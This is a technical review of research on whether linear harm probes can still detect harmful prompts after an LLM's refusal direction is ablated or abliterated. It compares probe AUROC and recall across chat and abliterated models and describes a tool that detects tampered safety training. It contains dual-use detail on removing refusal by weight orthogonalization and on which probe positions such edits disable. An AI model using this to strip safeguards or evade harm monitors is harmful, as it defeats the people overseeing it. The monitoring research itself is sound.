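Harmful and harmless prompts can sometimes be told apart even when their averages are equal. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the averages, that nonlinear classifiers may still succeed, and that some linear scores can still rank the groups correctly. Suppose ten harmless prompts all score 0, nine harmful prompts score 1 and a tenth scores −9. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. Logistic regression would not produce this score, because the penalty for the −9 outweighs the gains on the other nine, but a method that optimizes the ranking directly might.

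Differences can also persist within subgroups. He and colleagues equalized the averages of numerical summaries of chest X-rays from patients with and without a chest tube, but could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, removing a direction computed from a broad mix of requests might leave a difference between harmful and harmless requests about chemistry, and a probe trained only on chemistry requests could use it.

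### Why the layer and token matter

Deleting a refusal direction meets the theorem's condition only if that direction is the difference in means for the layer, position and data that the probe uses. This can be true at one place in the model, the layer and token that the direction came from. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so their vector is the same difference that a harm probe would use there. In Llama-3 8B, that place is the fifth token from the end, at layer 12 of 32.

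At other layers and tokens, harmful and harmless activations may differ along another direction. If the angle between that direction and r̂ is θ, deleting r̂ shrinks the difference to sin θ times its original length, which is half at 30 degrees and 96% at 73 degrees.

Llorente-Saguer tested both situations in four small chat models. He summarized each prompt as one vector by taking the largest value of each entry across the request's tokens. When he deleted the difference in means of these vectors and fitted a new direction, the average AUROC fell to 0.598. It was near chance in Qwen2.5 (0.516) and Qwen3.5 (0.540), so the other two models averaged about 0.67. A result above 0.5 doesn't contradict the theorem, because his fitting method optimized the ranking of prompts rather than a convex loss, and the theorem doesn't cover new prompts.

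He then deleted a difference-in-means direction computed at the last template token, as in the usual recipe for a refusal direction. It came from the same layer as the first direction but was about 73 degrees away from it. At least 89% of the length of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained, and detection was essentially as good as before.

Both tests measure only the direct effect. Llorente-Saguer edited stored activations, so no later layer had to compute with the altered values.

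### The indirect effect

When someone removes refusal from a running model, each layer after the first deletion receives altered inputs. Let Δ be the resulting change in the activation at the probe's layer, before the final ablation there. The probe's score becomes

w · x − (w · r̂)(r̂ · x) + b + (w − (w · r̂)r̂) · Δ

For a probe perpendicular to r̂, this simplifies to w · x + b + w · Δ. The direct effect is zero, but w · Δ can be any size.

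In the worked example, a probe with weights u is perpendicular to r̂ and has a gap of 3. Suppose harmful prompts have those 3 units along u only because an earlier layer takes the component along r̂ and writes three-quarters of it along u. If ablation removes r̂ before that layer, the layer has nothing to copy and the probe's gap falls to zero. If the 3 units come from a source that doesn't depend on r̂, the probe keeps its whole gap. The average activations before the edit are the same in both cases, so measuring the angle between the probe and the refusal direction can't distinguish them.

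Deleting a direction can't change activations in earlier layers or at earlier tokens, which limits how far the indirect effect can spread. If only the template tokens after the request have a component along r̂, the deletion doesn't change the output of a probe on the request's own tokens, even when every token is ablated.

To try to erase a concept from every layer of a model, Belrose and colleagues edit one layer at a time, starting with the first. After each edit, they run the model to the next layer and compute a new deletion from the altered activations. Computing all the deletions on the unmodified model and applying them together may fail, because each deletion changes the activations that reach later layers.

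The usual refusal edit removes the same direction at every layer and token position, so later layers can still separate harmful from harmless prompts along other directions. Even at the layer and token position where the refusal direction was extracted, the theorem's condition may fail because ablations in earlier layers have already changed the activations.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

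Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether removing one direction can affect another that is perpendicular to it. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each in turn while the model read 128 harmful requests. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the direction they had not removed.

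Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Removing a perpendicular direction directly leaves the other component unchanged and shortens the activation, which would slightly increase the cosine similarity between the activation and the other direction. The decrease must therefore come from later layers computing on altered inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues found in other models that ablating directions perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction also weakened it.

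They therefore defined a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if ablating μ leaves the cosine similarity between λ and the activations unchanged at every layer, and ablating λ does the same for μ:

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

Here "x with μ ablated" means the activation the model computes when μ is removed from the start, so the definition includes indirect effects.

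To find such directions, Wollschläger and colleagues penalized changes in these similarities during their search. They applied the penalty only to the first 90% of the layers, because applying it too close to the output restricted the model's replies too much. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that controlled refusal, even though it and the difference in means barely affected each other. When they ablated several independent directions together, each added direction suppressed refusal further, and ablating four or more suppressed it more than ablating the difference in means alone.

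A harm probe needs only half of this condition. Removing the refusal direction should not weaken the probe's direction, but it doesn't matter whether removing the probe's direction affects refusal.

The experiment doesn't show how much removing a refusal direction would weaken a harm probe. Both directions it tested controlled refusal, so they may depend on each other more than a harm probe depends on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also measured the effect only on harmful prompts. If removal lowers a probe's scores equally on harmless prompts, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts stays the same.

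*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero but left linear probes for moral content at 100% accuracy. The model's moral judgments also barely changed. The refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the moral directions, with only a tenth of its length in the space they span, so the direct effect of ablating it should have been small.

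This is limited evidence about harm probes. The moral probes had reached 100% at every stage of training, so the task was probably too easy to reveal a moderate loss. The same study found that refusal in OLMo-3 depends mainly on a signal for harm and much less on broader moral content, so a harm probe could be closer to the removed direction than the moral probes were.

### Run-time ablation and edited weights

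Run-time ablation and a complete weight edit produce the same activations, including any indirect effects of removing the direction, so a probe that reads the residual stream gives the same score under both. Researchers can therefore test a probe against a complete weight edit by ablating the direction at run time, without making a new model file.

Under run-time ablation, a probe can still read the component along r̂ in two cases. The first is when the monitoring software reads an activation just before the ablation subtracts the direction. The second is when the probe reads the output of a single step of a layer before the model adds it to the stream. Shah and colleagues, for example, read the output of the attention step, in which the model combines information from different tokens. The original matrix still writes along r̂ in that output, because run-time ablation removes the component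 only from the total, whereas an edited matrix writes nothing along r̂.

The complete edit that Arditi and colleagues describe covers the token embeddings, any position embeddings, the attention and feed-forward output matrices in every layer, and any biases added with those matrices. Any part the edit leaves out keeps writing along r̂.

Suppose that in the worked example four layers each contribute 1 of the 4 units along r̂, and an edit removes only one layer's contribution. Ignoring indirect effects, 3 units remain, and the probe's gap falls from 4.8 to 4.2, rather than to 2.4 as it does when all 4 units are removed. The output of a probe that reads a layer before the edited one doesn't change. The edit might still stop the model from refusing, if refusal depends on what the edited layer contributes.

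This result is limited evidence about harm probes. The moral probes reached 100% at every stage of training, so the task was probably too easy to reveal a moderate drop. The same study found that refusal in OLMo-3 depends mainly on a signal for harm and much less on broader moral content, so a harm probe could be closer to the removed direction than the moral probes were.

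## Does a model represent harm separately from refusal?

Whether a harm probe still works after the refusal direction is removed depends on what that direction represents. If it represents the model's perception of harm, little would remain for a probe to detect. But it may instead represent a later decision to refuse, which the model bases on a separate representation of harm that could survive the removal. Most evidence since 2025 supports this second view, although much of it comes from small models, and Llama-3.1 8B fits it less well than other models do.

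### The case for the perception reading

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, treated the refusal direction as a linear predictor of how harmful a request is. They computed it from 500 harmful AdvBench instructions and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. On their account, a jailbreak works by shrinking the activation's component along this direction, so the model represents a malicious prompt as more benign.

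Yu and colleagues tested four kinds of jailbreak on three models. On average, successful jailbreaks shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the activations' component along the refusal direction to its average value on the original harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

The decision reading predicts the same results. If the direction represents a decision to refuse, a successful jailbreak has to weaken it, and restoring it should bring refusal back, whatever the model represents about harm. The prompts can't separate the two readings, because the harmful prompts in AdvBench and Alpaca are nearly the same ones the model refuses. Yu and colleagues also took their activations at the token where "the model decides whether to refuse or comply".

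### Requests where harm and refusal come apart

Zhao and colleagues looked for requests on which the two readings would lead to different results. Using Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they first left out the template tokens that normally follow a request. Refusal rates on AdvBench fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form while the model processes those tokens, though some of the drop may occur because an incomplete template is an unusual input.

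They then collected two kinds of mistakes. One was harmful requests that a model answered, many of them from Sorry-Bench, a test set that covers 44 categories of unsafe request. The other was harmless requests that it refused, taken from XSTest, where harmless questions contain words such as "kill" or "strangle". For each activation x, they computed

s = cos(x, μ_refused) − cos(x, μ_answered)

where μ_refused is the average activation on harmful requests that the model refused, and μ_answered is the average on harmless requests that it answered. A positive s means that x is closer to the refused harmful requests. The mistakes changed sides between the two token positions:

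| Request | Closer at the instruction position to | Closer at the template position to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations grouped mainly by harm at the end of the request and mainly by refusal just before the reply. The grouping by harm held across the layers of all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighboring tokens, and the end of the request was the only position where both kinds of mistakes grouped by harm in every model.

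These are averages, and some of the harmful requests that Llama-2 answered looked harmless at the instruction position. The harmless comparison group also included XSTest questions that the model had answered, which may have made the refused XSTest questions more likely to fall on the harmless side.

### A question that reverses the answer

Zhao and colleagues next computed two directions, each a difference in mean activations. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the instruction position, and the refusal direction is the difference between refused and answered requests at the template position. In Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of around 0.1.

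Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. These results alone can't show that the directions do different things, since a model could refuse because it treats the request as harmful or because it is pushed directly toward refusing.

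To separate these causes, Zhao and colleagues devised a reply-inversion task. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Treating the request as harmful now leads to an agreeable word, while a push toward refusal leads to "No", a typical refusal word. In Qwen2, the two directions had these effects:

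| Change to the activations | Harmless request, normally "No" | Harmful request, normally "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness direction added | Shifts toward "Certainly" | – |
| Harmfulness direction subtracted | – | Shifts toward "No" |
| Refusal direction added | Mostly stays "No" | – |
| Refusal direction subtracted | Tends toward "Certainly" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The opposite effects are causal evidence that the two directions represent different things, because the researchers changed the activations themselves instead of comparing different requests. If both directions represented harm, adding either one to a harmless request should shift the answer toward "Certainly", and if both represented refusal, toward "No". The researchers found similar results in Llama-3 and with other wordings of the question.

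However, they added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the template. Some of the contrast may therefore come from where they added the directions. In a fairer comparison, they took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several token positions and added each one only before the question. The direction from the instruction position changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama-3.

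Attempts to repeat the harmfulness result have had mixed success. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson reports that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama-3.1 8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which matched the strength of the change and included a random direction, the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them toward "safe".

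Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. In the reply-inversion task, subtracting that harmfulness direction produced "No" for all the hate, harassment and violence requests. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction across all categories did so for 52%. A model may therefore have several related harm signals that feed into a more uniform refusal.

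### How much a low cosine similarity shows

Later studies also found nearly perpendicular harm and refusal directions. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. The change was about six times as large at layer 18 as at layer 11, while harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart, relative to their spread, at layer 9. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

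These low similarity values depend partly on the prompts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) attributed a similarity of about 0.1 largely to harmless prompts that a model had refused because they contained alarming words. It found that refusal depends mainly on harm when a test separates harm from wording.

The token position matters at least as much. In GPT-OSS 20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between a harm direction at the instruction position and a refusal direction at a later token. When both directions came from the instruction position and from overlapping sets of prompts, the similarity after rescaling each dimension was 0.977. These two directions were bound to be similar because the calculations behind them were almost the same. Neither number is enough on its own to establish whether the model represents harm and refusal separately.

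A low but nonzero similarity can also arise by chance. Reblitz-Richardson found that, at the template token where the model prepares its reply, activations effectively vary along only 8 to 15 dimensions in all four models tested. At tokens in the request, the number was above 33 in the three models for which the study gives a figure. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions are often far from perpendicular. At the template token in OLMo-3, the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgment had a cosine similarity of 0.10, but 5% of comparable random pairs exceeded 0.41. A similarity of 0.3 there would not be evidence that two directions are related, although it would be if random directions were spread over all 4,096 dimensions.

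### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson also tested which information moves a model toward refusal. The main experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. In one illustrative pair, one request is for help embezzling an employer's funds and the other is for help handling them honestly.

The method, interchange patching, replaces part of the model's internal computation on one request with the same part from the paired request. The experiment measured how far this moved the activation along the refusal direction and, separately, along a direction for moral judgment. A full replacement gives the total effect. Replacing only the components within a chosen set of dimensions gives the share of the effect that passes through those dimensions.

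Reblitz-Richardson chose dimensions that capture moral content, found by contrasting moral and neutral texts, and widened the set from one to 16:

| Dimensions of moral content replaced | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgment kept changing as the set of moral dimensions grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. A single harm direction accounted for 33% of the effect on refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral dimensions together, and random directions accounted for almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and very little on the wider moral content the model uses to judge right and wrong.

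The experiment is better evidence that most of that moral content doesn't affect refusal than that refusal depends only on harm. About two-thirds of the effect on refusal came from something other than the single harm direction, and the study doesn't identify what. The difference between judgment and refusal is also statistically uncertain. One comparison gave a gap of 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling it would take about 140 pairs. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a related test, so the experiment measured changes inside the model more than actual refusals.

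The main causal test covered only OLMo-3, and smaller checks on other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1 8B, the moral dimensions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of that on judgment, while a harm direction alone accounted for 59% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in that model seems to draw on broad moral content, and removing it also made the model's moral judgments less accurate. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs for a clear answer. In GPT-OSS, the refusal direction resembled the harm direction more than other moral content, but this is only a correlation.

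Llama-3.1 still fits the decision reading in one respect, because its refusal depends on information that the model also uses for other purposes and that isn't merely a signal to refuse. But this overlap means that removing refusal from Llama-3.1 could disturb more of what a probe uses than the same edit would in OLMo-3.

### From recognizing harm to writing a refusal

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, something in it has to turn the representation of harm into refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this process through the two steps of each layer. Attention combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward step, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately.

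Weng and colleagues compared 18 chat models with the base models they came from, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear probes to find harm information in the output of each step. The probes on attention outputs had a higher average AUROC than the other probes in all 36 models, and their advantage was largest in early layers.

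To measure refusal, they used the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activation into next-word predictions. They applied it to the residual stream before and after each attention and feed-forward step and compared the scores of refusing and complying words. A step adds to refusal if it raises the scores of refusing words more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. In all 18 chat models, the feed-forward steps added more to refusal than the attention steps did.

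Comparing base and chat models gives further evidence that the two stages are separate. Harm was already easy to detect in the base models, and chat training did not consistently make it easier. But chat training increased the feed-forward steps' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of these steps' positive contributions in base models and 64% in chat models. This measure may miss earlier signs of refusal because the matrix it uses is designed for the last layer, but that limitation applies to both base and chat models, so it doesn't easily explain the increase.

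These results suggest that harm information can exist separately from refusal. A probe can detect harm in a base model before developers train it to refuse. The probe could be relying on topics or wording instead of a judgment of harm, but that information would also be present without refusal training.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, show a similar separation over time. In six Qwen models, probes detected harm throughout the reasoning, although less well in the middle. The feed-forward layers contributed little to refusal until the model was about to begin its answer, when their contribution rose sharply.

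Weng and colleagues then tested whether the two stages are causally connected. They ran a harmless request but replaced the attention outputs in selected layers with those from a matched harmful request. In a further run, they made the same replacement but restored the original feed-forward outputs in later layers. All these changes were at the token just before the reply. With reasoning turned off, the models refused this many of 100 harmless requests:

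| Model | No change | Harmful attention outputs | Harmful attention outputs, original feed-forward outputs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |

In three of the models, harm information brought in by attention caused extra refusals, and most of these refusals disappeared when later feed-forward steps could not respond to that information. Qwen3.5 did not show this pattern in its replies. The effect was weak in the models tested with reasoning turned on.

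On 50 new pairs of requests, restoring the feed-forward steps removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of the shift toward refusing words. As a control, restoring the attention outputs in the same later layers removed at most 19.2%, and in two of the three models it made the shift larger. The exact choice of layers mattered less. In Gemma, restoring a random set of later feed-forward steps removed 73.5% of the shift caused by harmful attention outputs, compared with 82.3% for the chosen set. The models therefore seem to convert harm into refusal over many layers.

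### What happens to refusal when harm is removed

If refusal depends on a harm signal, removing that signal should reduce refusals. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tried this with 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refused. They fitted a harm direction at each layer and removed it from one layer at a time:

| Layer where the harm direction was removed | Llama-3.1 8B refusals | OLMo-2 7B refusals |
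|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer where the harm signal rises fastest, usually 14 to 18 | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

The large drop in the middle layers suggests that the direction helps cause refusal. Mohammad and Bayazıt don't report a comparison with random directions, but removing a random direction usually has little effect. Reblitz-Richardson removed five random directions, one at a time, from one layer of OLMo-3, and none of the removals changed whether the model refused any of 100 requests.

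A bigger problem is that Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted the harm direction at the last token before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by refusal. The direction may therefore partly represent refusal, and removing it would reduce refusals whether or not it does. Repeating the test with a direction fitted at the instruction position would be more informative.

Weng and colleagues' replacement experiments avoid this problem because they don't depend on fitting a harm direction. Together with the reply-inversion results, they suggest that the model represents harm while it reads the request, attention then carries that information to the template tokens, and later feed-forward steps turn it into a refusal.

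Separate representations of harm and refusal can therefore still be causally linked, with harm mainly influencing refusal. Adding the harm direction can make a model refuse, but the reply-inversion task shows that adding the refusal direction need not make the model treat the request as harmful. This link also explains why either direction can cause a refusal even when the two are nearly perpendicular.

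### Predictions for probes at each position

Removing a refusal direction taken from the template position should only slightly weaken a probe at the instruction position. Suppose the probe's weights point along the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and their cosine similarity with the removed direction is 0.1, as in Llama-2. The removal directly shrinks the gap between the two groups' average scores by the square of the similarity, which is 1% here and would be 9% at a similarity of 0.3. The value of 0.1 is an average, so some layers could lose more, and these figures leave out any indirect effects. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard detector reads the instruction position because a model may represent harm correctly there even when it wrongly answers or refuses.

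Removing the refusal direction is more likely to disable a probe fitted beforehand at the template position, because the probe's weights may lie close to that direction. The activations there also vary along fewer dimensions, so they may contain less harm information that doesn't overlap with refusal.

Some harm information could still remain in that case, because attention can continue to bring it from earlier tokens. A probe retrained on the edited model might therefore work again. Even without an edit, harm directions from the instruction position can be more dependable than those from the template position. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that they usually separated harmful from harmless prompts better in conversations where an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns.

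These predictions apply to changes that act on refusal after the model has represented harm. A change that weakened the harm signal could reduce refusals and also disable a probe at either position. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish damage to the harm representation from damage to the way the model uses it. Only a test of the activations can show whether a model that has stopped refusing still has a clear harm signal.

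## Can harm still be read from a model whose refusal has been removed?

The most direct test is to train a new harm probe on the activations of a model that no longer refuses and compare it with a probe trained on the original model. If the new probe works, the activations still contain information about harm. A probe installed before refusal was removed could still fail, because that information may have moved to another direction.

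In most tests so far, removing refusal has left the AUROC of refitted probes almost unchanged, though recall at a strict threshold has usually fallen a little. Nearly all the models are small, and the largest study used probes only on the tokens of the request, where earlier results suggest harm information should survive best.

### Twelve models with and without refusal

In April 2026, Llorente-Saguer compared the base, chat and abliterated versions of one model from each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. A Hugging Face publisher had made each abliterated version from the chat model by weight orthogonalization. The twelve models have between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters.

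He fitted a new direction on every model, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. He used another 50 of each to choose which layer to read. The test set had 670 harmful requests, including 300 from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which he had not used for fitting. It also had 750 harmless requests, including 250 XSTest questions that only sound dangerous.

Before running the models, he stripped the final punctuation mark from every prompt. All of his AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of his Alpaca prompts did, so a classifier using only final punctuation would have had an AUROC above 0.99.

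Base models have no chat template, so he gave all twelve models the bare request and took the largest value of each entry across the request's tokens. The selected layer was 22 of 24 in all three Qwen2.5 models, 19 of 26 in Gemma-3, and 5 or 6 of 16 in Llama-3.2. In Qwen3.5, the selected layer was 10 for the base model and 22 for the other two.

The averages given earlier, an AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 79.7% at a 1% false-positive rate, cover all twelve models. These are the results for the chat and abliterated ones:

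| Family | AUROC, chat | AUROC, abliterated | Recall, chat | Recall, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.988 | 0.991 | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.981 | 0.980 | 76.6% | 74.2% |

Llorente-Saguer states that the abliterated models match their chat counterparts to within 0.003 AUROC. This holds for Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, but his figures show drops of 0.007 and 0.005 in the Qwen models. These drops are small, and harm is still readable in all four abliterated models in the sense that a probe can separate these two kinds of prompt. This does not show whether the probe detects harm or only harmful-sounding words.

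Recall changed more. In Qwen2.5, the probe missed about 111 of 670 harmful requests in the chat model and about 189 in the abliterated model. This estimate is imprecise because limiting false alarms to 1% of 750 harmless prompts allows only seven or eight, so a few unusual prompts largely determine the threshold. The 95% interval for the abliterated model's recall runs from 45.5% to 84.0%, which includes the chat model's 83.4%.

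In the Qwen models, AUROC also fell more on requests from unfamiliar sources. In Qwen2.5, it fell from 0.996 to 0.992 for AdvBench against Alpaca, but from 0.970 to 0.953 for JailbreakBench against Alpaca. It did not fall on either comparison in Llama-3.2 or Gemma-3.

### A modest loss of recall

The same study has a second set of results that gives a clearer picture of recall. Here Llorente-Saguer used the plain difference in means instead of a direction optimized to rank the prompts, and he read all three versions of a model at the layer that had worked best for the base model. He also added three larger Qwen3.5 models. The directions behind these figures were again fitted separately on each version:

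| Model | AUROC, chat | AUROC, abliterated | Recall, chat | Recall, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.975 | 0.961 | 64.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.987 | 0.984 | 82.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.993 | 0.991 | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.994 | 0.991 | 90.7% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.995 | 0.991 | 89.3% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.988 | 0.988 | 82.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.979 | 0.977 | 75.1% | 71.2% |

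Recall is lower in the abliterated model in all seven pairs, by about 7 percentage points on average. This drop does not always show up in AUROC, which stayed at 0.988 for Llama-3.2 while recall fell by more than 12 points.

The size of the loss is uncertain. One layer earlier in Llama-3.2, the difference in means had slightly higher recall in the abliterated model (86.9%) than in the chat model (85.7%). All seven pairs also share the same test prompts, so they aren't seven independent results. Still, a drop in every pair suggests that abliteration usually lowers a refitted probe's recall.

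Results from the larger Qwen3.5 models show no sign that harm information disappears as models grow, but these models are all from one family, and the largest has 9 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from models with up to 72 billion parameters.

### Reading just before the reply

Llorente-Saguer never tested the abliterated models at the template position, where operators have good reason to put a probe. In his four chat models, probes that read this position averaged 90.8% recall, compared with 81.3% for probes that read the bare request.

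It is also the position where deleting a refusal direction should do the most damage. As described earlier, deleting the template position's difference in means from a chat model's stored activations made almost no difference to new probes on the request's own tokens. For new probes at the template position itself, AUROC fell sharply:

| Chat model | AUROC before deletion | AUROC of new probe after deletion |
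|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.988 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.999 | 0.601 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.994 | 0.729 |

Elsewhere, the study reports what appears to be the same test, with identical results for the Qwen models but 0.813 for Llama-3.2 and 0.788 for Gemma-3. The exact size of the drop is therefore unclear, but it is large in both versions.

A drop was predictable because the deleted direction came from the same layer and token that the probe read. An abliterated model may keep more harm information at that position, since its attention steps can still bring that information from earlier tokens. Testing abliterated models with their chat templates would show how much this matters.

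### An earlier test without harmful examples

In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (March 2026), Llorente-Saguer tried to detect harm in abliterated models with a method fitted only on harmless prompts. He ran 200 harmless Alpaca prompts through a model and found the direction along which their last-token activations varied most. For each new prompt, he measured the angle between its activation and this direction. He scored a prompt as more suspicious the further its angle was from the harmless average, whether larger or smaller.

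He tested the base, chat and abliterated versions of Qwen3.5 0.8B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. The method's AUROC for separating AdvBench prompts from new Alpaca prompts went from 0.950 in the chat model to 0.952 in the abliterated one for Qwen3.5, and from 0.942 to 0.937 for Qwen2.5. In Qwen3.5, the average angle was 67 degrees for harmless prompts and 103 degrees for harmful ones, before and after abliteration.

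The method would make a poor safeguard even with an unedited model. With Qwen3.5, catching 90% of the harmful prompts also meant flagging about 10% of the harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer also used the test prompts to choose each model's layer, which slightly inflates the scores.

A more serious problem is that the method may have detected something other than harm. The harmful prompts' angles varied by only about 2 degrees, compared with 15 for the harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer suggested that AdvBench prompts might share a template that makes their last-token activations nearly identical. He later found full stops in AdvBench, which are a simpler possible cause because the method reads the last token and the March study describes no step to remove punctuation.

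In the 12-model study, he tried a related angular score after removing the punctuation. Its AUROC was below 0.78 and its recall below 5% in every model. He had also changed the reference direction and the way he combined tokens, so punctuation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the March result is much weaker evidence that harm stays readable than the 12-model study is.

### Abliteration that narrows the gap

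A study of tampered models seems at first to contradict these results. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a tool from Google Cloud called AMS, which checks whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. It runs 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, such as a request to build an explosive device at home and a request to build a birdhouse at home. It takes the difference in means at the last token, projects the activations onto that direction and calculates

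separation = (average harmful projection − average harmless projection) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is pooled over the two groups. The tool reads the layer with the largest separation, among those between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. It computes a new direction for every model, so this is also a test of what remains after an edit and not of an installed probe.

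Messenger applied AMS to 14 models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and measured how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. These are seven of them:

| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, chat | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82 to 5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 4.66 | 2.91 to 7.21 | 5% |
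| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53 to 6.61 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, fine-tuned from Llama-3.1 8B chat | 5.45 | 2.36 to 6.08 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9, trained on data without refusals | 1.32 | 1.22 to 4.08 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 | 75% |

Messenger sorts the modified models into four classes:

- Models without safety training, such as Dolphin and the base models, have little separation.
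- Weight orthogonalization, as in the abliterated Llama, reduces the separation and rotates the direction. The new direction's cosine similarity with the original averaged 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.30 at layer 21.
- The abliteration used on Gemma rotates the direction less, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and barely changes the separation.
- Fine-tuning like DarkIdol's makes a model comply while leaving both the separation and the direction largely intact.

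The two abliterated models differ because their creators used different methods. The Llama model's creator used standard weight orthogonalization. The Gemma model's creator reported that this worked less well on Gemma 2, because that model rescales each step's output before adding it to the residual stream. Rescaling can bring back a component that the edit removed. For example, (4, −3) has no component along (0.6, 0.8), but doubling the first number gives (8, −3), which has a component of 2.4 in that direction. The Gemma model's creator therefore used a different kind of intervention and rescaled the embeddings.

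Each of the last three classes includes only one model or one pair of models, and the intervals are wide. The intervals for the chat and abliterated Llama models overlap. Point estimates also tend to be too high, because AMS uses the same prompts to pick the direction and measure the separation. In two of the rows above, and in one other chat model, the estimate falls outside its own interval or close to the edge.

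### How a narrower gap fits with a high AUROC

Messenger describes the change in Llama from 5.67 to 3.33 as a collapse, but a separation of 3.33 is still large for a classifier. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, each separation corresponds to a particular AUROC and recall:

| Separation | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5.67 | above 0.999 | above 99.9% |
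| 4.54 | 0.999 | 99% |
| 3.33 | 0.991 | 84% |
| 2.42 | 0.957 | 54% |
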